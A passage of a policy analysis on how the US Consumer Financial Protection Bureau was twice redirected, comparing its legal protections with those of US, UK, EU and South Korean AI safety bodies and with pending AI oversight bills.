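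Jackson agreed on 10 July. If the Senate confirms Johnson, the two sides must report to Jackson within two days. Otherwise they must tell her on 4 January whether they think the pause should end or continue, according to LexisNexis CourtLink's *1:25cv381, National Treasury Employees Union V. Vought* (2026). A confirmed director cannot start until the president completes the appointment and the director takes the oath, as Mondaq notes, so Johnson could have somewhat less than 60 days in office to review the plan.

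The two sides specified that the pause covers only the layoff plan, not other actions that might affect compliance with the injunction, including the order for staff to return to the office.

### When does shrinking become abolition?

Dodd-Frank lets the director decide how many people the bureau employs, so no staffing level marks when it ceases to exist. Jackson looked instead at what the leaders intended and whether the bureau was still doing the work Congress required. In February 2025, both pointed to abolition. The president had said he wanted to eliminate the bureau, officials were discussing which agencies would take over its functions, and nearly all employees had orders not to work.

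A plan that keeps a few hundred people is harder to judge. The leaders can say, as they did in April 2025, that those employees can perform every legal duty. A court then has to decide what performing a duty means. Jackson had already faced this problem with the complaints system. Martinez had sworn that the telephone line, website and database were working, but he admitted at the hearing that he meant only the equipment. He did not know who answered the phone or whether anyone was helping the callers. Her order therefore required the bureau to answer complaints as well as receive them.

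That approach works less well for examinations and enforcement, where the law sets no minimum. If the only test is whether the bureau performs specific legal duties, it could keep a complaints line, a small research unit and the required offices, do almost nothing else and still count as open. Congress told the bureau to regulate consumer finance, which suggests it wanted more. But the Supreme Court has warned against enforcing such broad instructions in court, because judges would have to decide for themselves how much regulation is enough.

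Evidence of intent could help a court tell a real reorganisation from a closure in stages, but intent is easier to hide once a lawsuit has begun. The emails of February 2025 were unusually candid. The plan of March 2026 is a formal document that explains how each division would meet its obligations, and it was written in the knowledge that a judge would read it. If Johnson adopts it, he can also point out that he told the Senate he did not intend to eliminate the bureau. The union would then probably have to prove, task by task, that 556 people cannot do the work the law requires.

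## Why the agency could be redirected twice

The bureau's opponents have changed what it does twice in eight years without repealing the law that created it. The four plausible reasons are that the bureau was young, the party that created it had lost power, a single director ran it, and the people it protects are poorly organised. The party's loss of power best explains when the changes happened, and the single director explains why they happened so quickly. The bureau's age explains very little. None of the four reasons explains why Vought went so much further than Mulvaney.

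### The bureau's age

Many political scientists used to assume that federal agencies almost never end, and that they become safer with age. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) tested the first belief by using the US government's official directory to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that 251 had ended by 1997. He gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In many cases, another agency took over the work.

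Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used most of the same data to study how an agency's risk of being abolished changes with age. They reasoned that politicians learn whether an agency works mainly from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Abolishing an agency is also expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have enough evidence. The risk should therefore be fairly low for a new agency, rise as evidence accumulates, and fall once the worst agencies are gone.

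The results broadly matched expectations. Of 398 agencies, 227 had ended by 1997. An agency's yearly risk of ending started low, peaked about five years after the agency began and then mostly declined. The timing of the peak is uncertain, because estimates range from two to 12 years depending on the model, and the article's conclusion gives 12.

The bureau was in its seventh year of operation, within the range of greatest risk, when Mulvaney arrived in November 2017, and in its 14th when Vought arrived in 2025. In one model with a separate risk estimate for each of an agency's first 20 years, year 14 has the lowest risk, although that estimate is very imprecise. If youth had been the main problem, the bureau should have been in more danger in 2017 than in 2025.

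Research on federal programmes raises the same difficulty. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that programmes become harder to change once they have survived for about a decade, partly because interest groups and officials have had time to build up around them. After Republicans won the House in 2010, the political scientist William Howell expected spending cuts to fall mainly on programmes from President Obama's first two years. The CFPB dates from those years, but Congress did not cut its funding cap until 2025, when the bureau was well over ten years old.

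These studies measured whether agencies closed, and the CFPB has not closed. Carpenter and Lewis set aside agencies that survive in law but lose their budgets or become ineffective, partly because they thought such cases were rare and often led to formal abolition anyway. By their definition, the CFPB survived both episodes. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), among others, also distinguish between ending an agency and ending a policy. The CFPB's new leaders kept the agency and most of the laws it enforces, but did much less with them.

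Age probably protects an agency better against closure than against redirection. Closing an agency that Congress created normally takes a new law, and an older agency has had longer to win over legislators who might block that law. But a director can redirect the agency by dropping lawsuits, which doesn't require legislators' votes.

Even old agencies can be closed. In 1961 President Kennedy founded the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, and in 1998 Congress wrote it into law. In January 2025 Trump froze foreign aid, and by March the administration had cancelled 83 percent of USAID's programmes. The State Department took over what remained on 1 July. Congress had not voted to abolish the agency, which was 63 years old, spent tens of billions of dollars a year and had long had supporters in both parties. One case cannot disprove a statistical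 tendency for older agencies to survive, but USAID's age did little to protect it from a president who acted without waiting for Congress.

### The party that created it lost power

Lewis found that a change of party was one of the main dangers to an agency. His model multiplies a baseline risk for the agency's age by a factor for each circumstance, such as a war or a new president. An agency's yearly risk was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. The largest increase, 236 percent, came when one party had controlled the whole government at the agency's creation and the other party had since taken full control.

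The CFPB faced a complete reversal of party control both times. Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress when it was created in 2010, and Republicans held all three in 2017–2018 and again in 2025–2026. The bureau did have the advantage of being created by statute. Agencies that Congress created this way were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which a president can usually undo alone.

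Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found a similar pattern for federal programmes. They followed every domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and recorded restructuring as well as termination, which comes closer to measuring redirection. Restructuring and termination were both common. Congress was most likely to cut, restructure or end a programme when its party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that created it.

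The bureau's own history shows which branch of government mattered most:

| Years | President | House | Senate | The bureau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Democrat | Democratic | Democratic | Congress creates it |
| 2011–2016 | Democrat | Republican | Democratic, then Republican from 2015 | Active under Cordray |
| 2017–2018 | Republican | Republican | Republican | Congress cancels the arbitration rule; Mulvaney takes over |
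| 2019–2020 | Republican | Democratic | Republican | Kraninger repeals the payday underwriting rule |
| 2021–2022 | Democrat | Democratic | Democratic | Uejio and Chopra rebuild it |
| 2023–2024 | Democrat | Republican | Democratic | Chopra stays active |
| 2025–2026 | Republican | Republican | Republican | Congress cuts the funding cap; Vought tries to close the bureau |

The bureau's direction has followed the White House, with a delay in 2017 while Cordray remained director. Cordray and Chopra were able to pursue their policies under a Republican House, as Kraninger was under a Democratic one. Control of Congress mattered for changes that needed a vote, such as cancelling rules and cutting the funding cap, and Republicans made those changes only while they held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

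Party control was the same in both episodes, so it cannot explain why they differed. Mulvaney had told the staff that the law did not allow him to shut the bureau, but in 2025 the president's officials prepared to lay off nearly everyone. Unlike Mulvaney, they were part of a much wider campaign to shrink the government. The Supreme Court had by then ended the director's protection from dismissal, so Trump could begin within two weeks of his inauguration instead of waiting ten months, as he had in 2017.

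### One director or several

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), on which Warren had modelled her original proposal, has five seats instead of one director, and in 2017 the law still protected its members from dismissal. Democrats held a majority when Trump took office and kept it into 2018. That February, a month after Mulvaney's memo to the CFPB's staff, the CPSC voted 3–1 to sue the pushchair maker Britax, against the wishes of its Republican acting chair. Republicans gained a majority later that year, and in November the commission settled the case without a recall. Having several protected members delayed the change of direction by more than a year.

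In 2025 the delay was much shorter. Trump dismissed the CPSC's three Democrats in May. Judge Matthew Maddox reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect on 23 July. One of the two remaining Republicans left in August, leaving the commission with a single member. The administration also proposed abolishing the CPSC and moving its work to the health department.

After Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the remaining Republicans changed many of its policies but also pursued large consumer cases they had inherited. They stopped defending a ban on contracts that keep workers from joining a competitor, and opened an investigation into Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. In September, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC lawsuit, filed under Biden's chair in 2023, over how it signed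 people up for Prime. The CFPB, by contrast, had dropped its case against Capital One, which involved a similar amount, seven months earlier.

The same president had removed Democrats from two multi-member consumer agencies, the FTC and the CPSC, and dismissed the director of a third, the CFPB. He wanted to close the CFPB and the CPSC, but he wanted to use the FTC, including its power to sue large technology companies. Having a single director made the CFPB easier to redirect quickly, but the number of people in charge of an agency had much less to do with whether the president wanted it to keep working. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss commissioners too, so even a delay like the CPSC's in 2017 would be unlikely today.

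### Few organised supporters

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. The CFPB estimated that its overdraft rule would save customers up to $5 billion a year, or about $225 for each household that paid overdraft fees. Few people will lobby Congress over $225, and those who don't lobby still benefit if others succeed. A large bank can lose many millions from such a rule and already employs lobbyists. Finance, insurance and property companies together spend more than $500 million a year on federal lobbying, although much of that has nothing to do with the CFPB.

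Lobbying may not have decided Congress's 2025 cancellation of the overdraft rule, because the votes divided almost entirely by party. The bureau's conduct in February 2025 is better evidence that organised users mattered. On the day Vought issued his stop-work order, mortgage lenders got an exception for the rate figure they need, while borrowers facing foreclosure waited 17 days for help. Work may have resumed in that order for other reasons, since a missing rate could have disrupted the whole mortgage market. Still, lenders were able to make the harm from a shutdown obvious within hours, which scattered borrowers could not do.

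The same difference may have helped the open banking rule, which a trade association defended in court when the bureau would not.

The bureau has less political protection than polls suggest. Surveys commissioned by consumer groups have repeatedly found that large majorities, including most Republicans, support it. But these surveys usually describe the bureau's work first, often in favourable terms. A voter who agrees with the description may know little about the bureau and choose a candidate for other reasons. Republican legislators opposed the CFPB for 15 years without obvious harm at elections.

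The bureau did have organised allies, including its staff union, consumer groups and Democratic state attorneys general. They could not stop Congress from cutting its funding, but they won the court orders that prevented mass layoffs and restored the bureau's money. An organisation does not have to be large to have standing to sue.

### What Chopra restored

Between 2021 and 2024, new leaders reversed at least some of the first redirection. Dave Uejio began the reversal within weeks of becoming acting director in January 2021, and Rohit Chopra took over in October.

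| Change made in 2017–2020 | What happened under Biden | Time after January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kraninger limited the use of the ban on "abusive" practices | Uejio withdrew her policy | 2 months |
| Mulvaney stopped examining lenders for violations of the Military Lending Act | The bureau resumed these examinations | 5 months |
| Spending fell by nearly 20 percent | It rose by about 40 percent from its 2019 level | About 2 years |
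| Kraninger repealed the payday underwriting rule | The bureau did not restore it | – |
| Congress cancelled the arbitration rule | The bureau could not issue a similar rule without a new law | – |

Enforcement recovered too. In December 2022, 14 months after Chopra arrived, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3.7 billion over its handling of car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, the largest settlement in the bureau's history. Mulvaney had left most of the staff in place, so Chopra still had experienced people, but a director appointed in 2029 would have far fewer.

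Rules took Chopra much longer, and four years was too short to establish most of them. He finished six major ones, on small-business lending data, credit card late fees, open banking, payment apps, overdrafts and medical debt. The earliest came in March 2023 and the last four between October 2024 and January 2025. By late 2026, courts had cancelled two and Congress another two, including the payment apps rule, which would have let the bureau examine large technology companies. The bureau had narrowed the small-business rule and was rewriting the one on open banking.

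Chopra's critics think he helped cause the backlash. In March 2022 the bureau changed its examination manual, without asking for public comment, to tell examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice in any financial product. This included bank accounts, which the lending discrimination laws do not cover. The US Chamber of Commerce and banking groups sued, and in September 2023 a Texas judge ruled that the change went beyond the bureau's powers. Critics saw the change as part of a habit of making policy through manuals, guidance and lawsuits. Chopra also took on technology companies, which had been less important among the bureau's opponents in 2017. In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen complained on a popular podcast that the bureau terrorised financial start-ups. Elon Musk posted "Delete CFPB" that month, and ten weeks later his cost-cutting team was in the bureau's headquarters.

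His supporters can answer that caution would have achieved little. Republicans had opposed the bureau before it had a director, and the House voted in 2017 to take away much of its power. Kraninger's restraint did not persuade either party to accept her version of the bureau as a settled compromise. The administration also dismantled USAID, even though that agency had never taken enforcement action against banks. Under a more cautious director, the bureau might have won fewer refunds over the previous four years and still ended up under Vought.

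Chopra's broad use of the bureau's powers probably made it new enemies and gave companies better legal arguments against some of its rules. It is a less convincing explanation for the attempt to close the bureau, because agencies with very different records faced similar attempts.

### States and private lawsuits

Some consumer protection continued outside the bureau. The first retreat led to a lasting change in California, which in 2020 turned its banking department into the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation and gave it broader powers, partly modelled on the CFPB's. During the second retreat, in December 2025, New York expanded its main consumer protection statute, which had covered only deceptive conduct, to let the attorney general sue over unfair and abusive practices too.

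States may do more after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won five attorney general posts from Republicans, according to Sheppard's *A Blue Wave Reshapes The Consumer Finance Landscape* (2026). The law firm expects new attorneys general in states including Texas, Georgia and Ohio to be able to join or lead multistate investigations, but cautions that no one can tell from the results which cases they will choose.

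The District of Columbia's bar association also offered a course, "Mind the Gap", on claims that private lawyers can bring now that the CFPB has stopped pursuing them. The law firm Ballard Spahr sees the course as a sign that private enforcement is becoming an established field. It expects the effects to continue after the bureau recovers, and thinks that recovery could begin in January 2029. The course does not show how many such lawsuits lawyers have filed or won, and Ballard Spahr defends companies, so it has a commercial reason to warn them about new risks.

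The Capital One case gives a rough idea of what private lawsuits can recover. In 2025 the bank agreed to pay $425 million to settle a class action over the same savings accounts as the bureau's dropped lawsuit. State attorneys general objected that this was too little, and in November a judge refused to approve the settlement, sending the two sides back to negotiate. Customers were still better off than if the CFPB's case had been their only chance, but $425 million was about a fifth of the $2 billion the bureau had claimed.

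Many customers cannot bring a class action, because their contracts contain the arbitration clauses that Cordray's cancelled rule would have restricted. State attorneys general can enforce the bureau's rules against a national bank under Dodd-Frank, but they cannot sue it under the act's general ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. States also generally cannot examine national banks. State and private lawsuits can therefore replace some of the CFPB's public cases, but they are a poor substitute for examiners who find problems before customers know about them.

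### What a Democratic Congress can do

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, while Trump remains president until January 2029. Warren will probably chair the Senate Banking Committee, according to Jones Walker's *Oversight Is Coming* (2026). Maxine Waters is the favourite to lead the House Financial Services Committee, but Sean Casten is challenging her.

Gesmer Updegrove's *Democrats Take Congress* (2026) points out that the election changes who runs congressional committees, but not existing law or the officials in office. Paoletta can stay at the bureau and keep its current priorities. Jones Walker expects Democrats to rely on hearings, investigations and public pressure, because Trump is unlikely to sign the laws they want. CBS News' *What Trump's final 2 years in office will look like* also predicts investigations, as well as difficulty confirming nominees.

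Hearings can produce information that the bureau has not disclosed, such as why it dropped each lawsuit. Vought first testified before the House Financial Services Committee as head of the bureau in July 2026, 17 months after he took over. Williams (2026) reported in *Democrats preview tough oversight of CFPB post midterms* that Vought was unapologetic about his cuts. Republicans controlled the committee at the time. A Democratic chair can call officials more often and subpoena those who refuse to come.

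Enforcing a subpoena against the administration is slow, though. Congress can vote to hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, and he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. A similar delay from early 2027 would last until the spring of 2029.

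Congress cannot order the bureau to examine a particular bank or revive a lawsuit. It could pass a law that set a minimum number of examinations or restored the old funding cap, but Trump could veto it, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. They have a better chance of adding a smaller requirement to a spending bill that the president needs. The law that made the bureau publish its funding requests is an example. Restoring the cap would be a much bigger concession, and Democrats would have to decide whether they wanted it more than whatever else they could get in the same negotiation.

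### Elections and statutes

Defenders of the new leaders can argue that redirection is how democracy should work. The bureau decides which companies to sue and how strictly to read the law, and those decisions affect millions of people. If an election could not change those decisions, officials chosen by the losing side would keep making them. Democrats accepted this in 2021, when Biden removed Kraninger on his first day and the bureau became more active. Congress also gave the director wide discretion, so a director who brings fewer cases may be using the law as Congress wrote it.

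This is a good defence of most of what Mulvaney did, and of much of the April 2025 change in priorities. But it does not justify closing the bureau or refusing to request money for its legal duties, because a president has to carry out a law until Congress repeals it. An election is also a poor guide to what voters want for one agency. Project 2025 recommended abolishing the CFPB, but Trump repeatedly distanced himself from Project 2025 during the campaign.

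In June 2025 Senate Republicans tried to set the bureau's funding cap at zero in their budget bill. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, concluded that this did not qualify for the procedure that needs only a simple majority. Republicans could not find the 60 votes they would otherwise need, so they settled for a smaller cut. The 60-vote requirement can be criticized for letting a minority of senators protect a law that most senators oppose, but the Senate could change that rule openly and has chosen to keep it.

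Republicans have since acknowledged that they need new legislation. At the July 2026 hearing, they asked Vought how to write a law that would permanently limit the bureau, and they broadly agreed that reversing its policies was not enough (Berry, 2026, *Republicans ask CFPB's Vought how to curb agency's power*).

Four months later, voters elected a Congress whose leaders want the bureau to do more. If winning an election were enough to override the 2010 law, the president and the new Congress could claim conflicting mandates. Under the Constitution, existing law stays in force until both chambers and the president agree to change it, or Congress overrides a veto.

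## How AI safety bodies compare with the CFPB

The CFPB's staff and allies could defend it in court because Congress had created it and given it duties by law. Most AI safety bodies have no such law. Governments began setting them up in late 2023, mainly to test whether the most advanced AI models could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.

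The United States and the United Kingdom both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The European Union followed with its AI Office in early 2024, and South Korea opened an institute in November 2024. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

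| Feature | CFPB | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | South Korea's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own statute | Commerce secretary's decision | Ministers' decision | European Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Statute that lets the science minister run an institute |
| Head | President appoints and can dismiss; Senate confirms | Commerce secretary appoints and can dismiss | Civil servant in the technology ministry | Commission official | Appointee within a state-funded research institute |
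| Money | Federal Reserve, up to about $467 million in fiscal 2026 | Congress, up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Ministry's budget, about £66 million a year | Commission's budget | Mainly government funds |
| Mandatory duties | Many | None of its own | None in statute | The Commission must supervise general-purpose models | Law lists tasks, but the minister need not run an institute |
| Power over companies | Rules, examinations, lawsuits, fines | None | None | Can demand documents and test models; the Commission can fine | None, but the ministry can investigate and fine |
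| Staff protection | Civil service law; pay must match the Fed's | Civil service law | Civil service rules | EU staff rules | Research institute's terms |
| Founded | 2010 | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 |

### Legal basis

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Commerce Department then set up the US institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for industry. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because Commerce had created it under NIST's general powers, but Commerce still decides its role. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "designated" it as industry's main government contact for testing advanced AI.

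A secretary who can create a unit like the US centre can also close it, so the separation-of-powers argument that the CFPB's staff union made would not help the centre.

British ministers also set up their institute without a statute. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised a law that would make it a body at arm's length from ministers, but Parliament has not passed one. Such a law would protect the institute less than a similar law would in the United States, because a new British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can usually repeal its predecessor's laws.

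The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which could reorganise it without new legislation. But the office's powers come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024. The Commission would have to propose any repeal of the act, and both the Parliament and the governments would have to agree.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under the act, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute, so a later minister could stop operating it without breaking the law. A CFPB director who closed the complaints unit would break the law.

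### The renaming of the US institute

Under Biden, the US institute's stated mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Lutnick changed its name and mission. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

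The new mission still includes testing AI systems for national security risks. It focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and leaves out individual rights. It also makes the centre responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The centre therefore has to test American companies' models and also defend those companies against foreign regulators, which could include the EU AI Office.

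In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That is a fair description of the testing, since NIST later announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre evaluate their models before release. But NIST also said that earlier agreements now had new terms to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI policy.

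"Safety" had become a partisan word by then. The 2024 Republican platform said Biden's AI order imposed "radical left-wing ideas", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Dropping the word may have made it easier for the new administration to keep the institute. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of a related consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. The consortium now concentrates on innovation and adoption but still has task groups on AI's risks and on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

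The centre's third name probably comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers only "non-statutory documents", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so a centre that Congress had named would have kept its legal name. The mission hardly changed this time. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost identical to the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

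Lutnick redirected the institute far more easily than Mulvaney redirected the CFPB. Mulvaney spent months in court over his right to run the bureau, while Lutnick only issued a statement. No law defined the institute's mission, so its supporters had little basis for a lawsuit.

### Who appoints and dismisses the head

The director of the US centre does not need Senate confirmation, so the 210-day limit that eventually removed Vought from the CFPB does not apply. The centre had two directors in four months in 2026. Collin Burns left in April, less than a week after he started. The White House had discovered that he used to work for the AI company Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

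His replacement, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, resigned in July. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration did not disclose why. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), an official told reporters that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Since Fall resigned, Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has also been the centre's acting director. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

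The White House has meanwhile become more involved in running the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

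In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described a looser arrangement. According to two former officials, the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expect closer ties to the president to give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Either or both could happen. No law gives the centre any independence, although Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department.

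British ministers have less control over who runs their institute. A 2010 law requires departments to choose most civil servants on merit through open competition, so a minister cannot normally install an ally as the institute's head. Ministers still set its priorities, however. The head of the EU AI Office is also a career official and works under a politically appointed commissioner.

### Money

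According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress provided "up to" $10 million for the US centre in fiscal 2026. That is about 2 percent of the CFPB's reduced cap for the same year. Like the CFPB's cap, it is a maximum without a minimum, so the department could probably spend less on the centre and more on NIST's other work.

The UK institute receives about eight times as much, by the Associated Press's estimate, although far fewer of the leading AI companies are British. Its money comes from its ministry's budget, so the government could cut it without a separate vote in Parliament. The EU AI Office is somewhat better protected, because the EU plans its spending seven years at a time, but the Commission decides how much of its own budget and staff the office gets. Unlike the CFPB, none of these bodies has a source of money outside its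 government's normal budget.

### Duties and powers

No law requires the US centre to test a model or publish a result. Congress did pass a law in January 2021 ordering NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published two years later. But NIST can perform such duties without the centre.

In 2026 the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, the Associated Press reported. The centre had earlier assessed Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but disclosed little about its methods, according to NDTV. The law requires the CFPB to report to Congress on complaints, but the centre broke no law when it stopped publishing.

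The centre also needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required agencies to develop a system in which companies could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

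The government can still block AI models when it wants to. That same month it blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Lutnick lifted the ban after concluding that the company had addressed the government's concerns, NDTV reported. The power to block models therefore lies with the centre's superiors, who can use it without publishing any test results.

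The UK institute also depends on agreements with companies. In South Korea, the science ministry can investigate companies and fine them up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the safety institute cannot. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year.

The EU AI Office has the most in common with the CFPB. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It can demand documents from the companies that provide these models and test the models itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

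The Commission has much the same freedom over casework as a CFPB director. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" impose fines and has no minimum number of investigations to open, so if it wanted lighter regulation it could open fewer cases. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about its provider, and an independent panel of scientists can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, but neither can force the Commission to impose a fine. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

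### Staff and age

Employees of the US centre generally have the same civil service protection as other federal workers, but this protects them against dismissal more than against a change in their work. The centre is so small that moving three senior officials could have a large effect, without mass layoffs. It also competes for staff with AI companies that pay far more, and it has no equivalent of the rule that the CFPB must match the Fed's pay.

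The American and British institutes both turned three in November 2026. By Carpenter and Lewis's estimates, the US centre is approaching the age at which American agencies are most likely to end, and its lack of a statute adds to that risk. But it is a small unit inside NIST and may not behave like the larger agencies they studied. Its name has already changed twice, and part of its mission has changed. A full move to the White House would also change its location, and it would then nearly meet Lewis's definition of an agency that has ended.

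Three of the four bodies have survived a change of the party in power. In Britain, a Conservative government founded the institute, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. South Korea's institute opened under President Yoon Suk Yeol and continued under Lee Jae-myung of the rival party, who took office in June 2025. The American and British bodies survived with a narrower set of risks to work on.

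### Bills to give the US centre a statute

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the US centre into law. The bill, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

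Roll Call reported that Obernolte thought $20 million was "insufficient" for the work the bill would give the centre. He proposed providing $100 million a year and removing the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's Republican chairman also favoured more money.

The unanimous vote for the bill contrasts sharply with the vote on the CFPB's founding law, which had almost no Republican support. If Congress passed the bill with similar support, neither party would have an obvious reason to undo it. But Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would combine a statute for the centre with limits on many state AI laws. Those limits are far more divisive. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from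 the budget bill.

In November, Obernolte still hoped to pass an AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti.

Other proposals would let the government compel companies to do things, but they disagree about which agency should have that power:

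| Proposal | Who would get the power | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | Commerce secretary | Require incident reports and independent audits; allow emergency orders to suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| SAFE AI Act (Senator Mark Warner, Democrat) | NIST | Lead a process to test and verify models |
| American AI Security Act (Josh Gottheimer, Democrat, and Mike Lawler, Republican) | National Security Agency (NSA) | Review powerful models for up to 60 days before release |
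| AI Kill Switch Act (Ted Lieu, Democrat) | Homeland security secretary | Order companies to shut down systems that cause certain catastrophes |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes all of these except the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk reported that the bill would generally require a company to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but would let it go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Congress could therefore make testing mandatory but assign it to another body instead of the US centre.

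None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills that do not pass by January will have to start again in a new Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. Trump could still veto any bill. Crowell & Moring expect interest from both parties but cannot predict what divided government will produce.

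### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI work and keep the United States ahead of other countries. It reports to him and his chief of staff. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel agency.

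None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, and Trump did not mention the US centre in his announcement. In July, the White House had already left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, NDTV reported.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them, so the report is due in early February 2027, counting from the announcement. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force will also review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and recommend improvements that need no new law. The report could lead to a clear role for the centre or to the transfer of its work to an intelligence agency.

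The centre had no duties or powers of its own, so the Force has not formally taken any from it. But the Force gives AI companies and other agencies another, more senior group to deal with. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that Clayton's and Michael's roles push model safety towards secret national security decisions. He thinks this overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

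### Where the comparison breaks down

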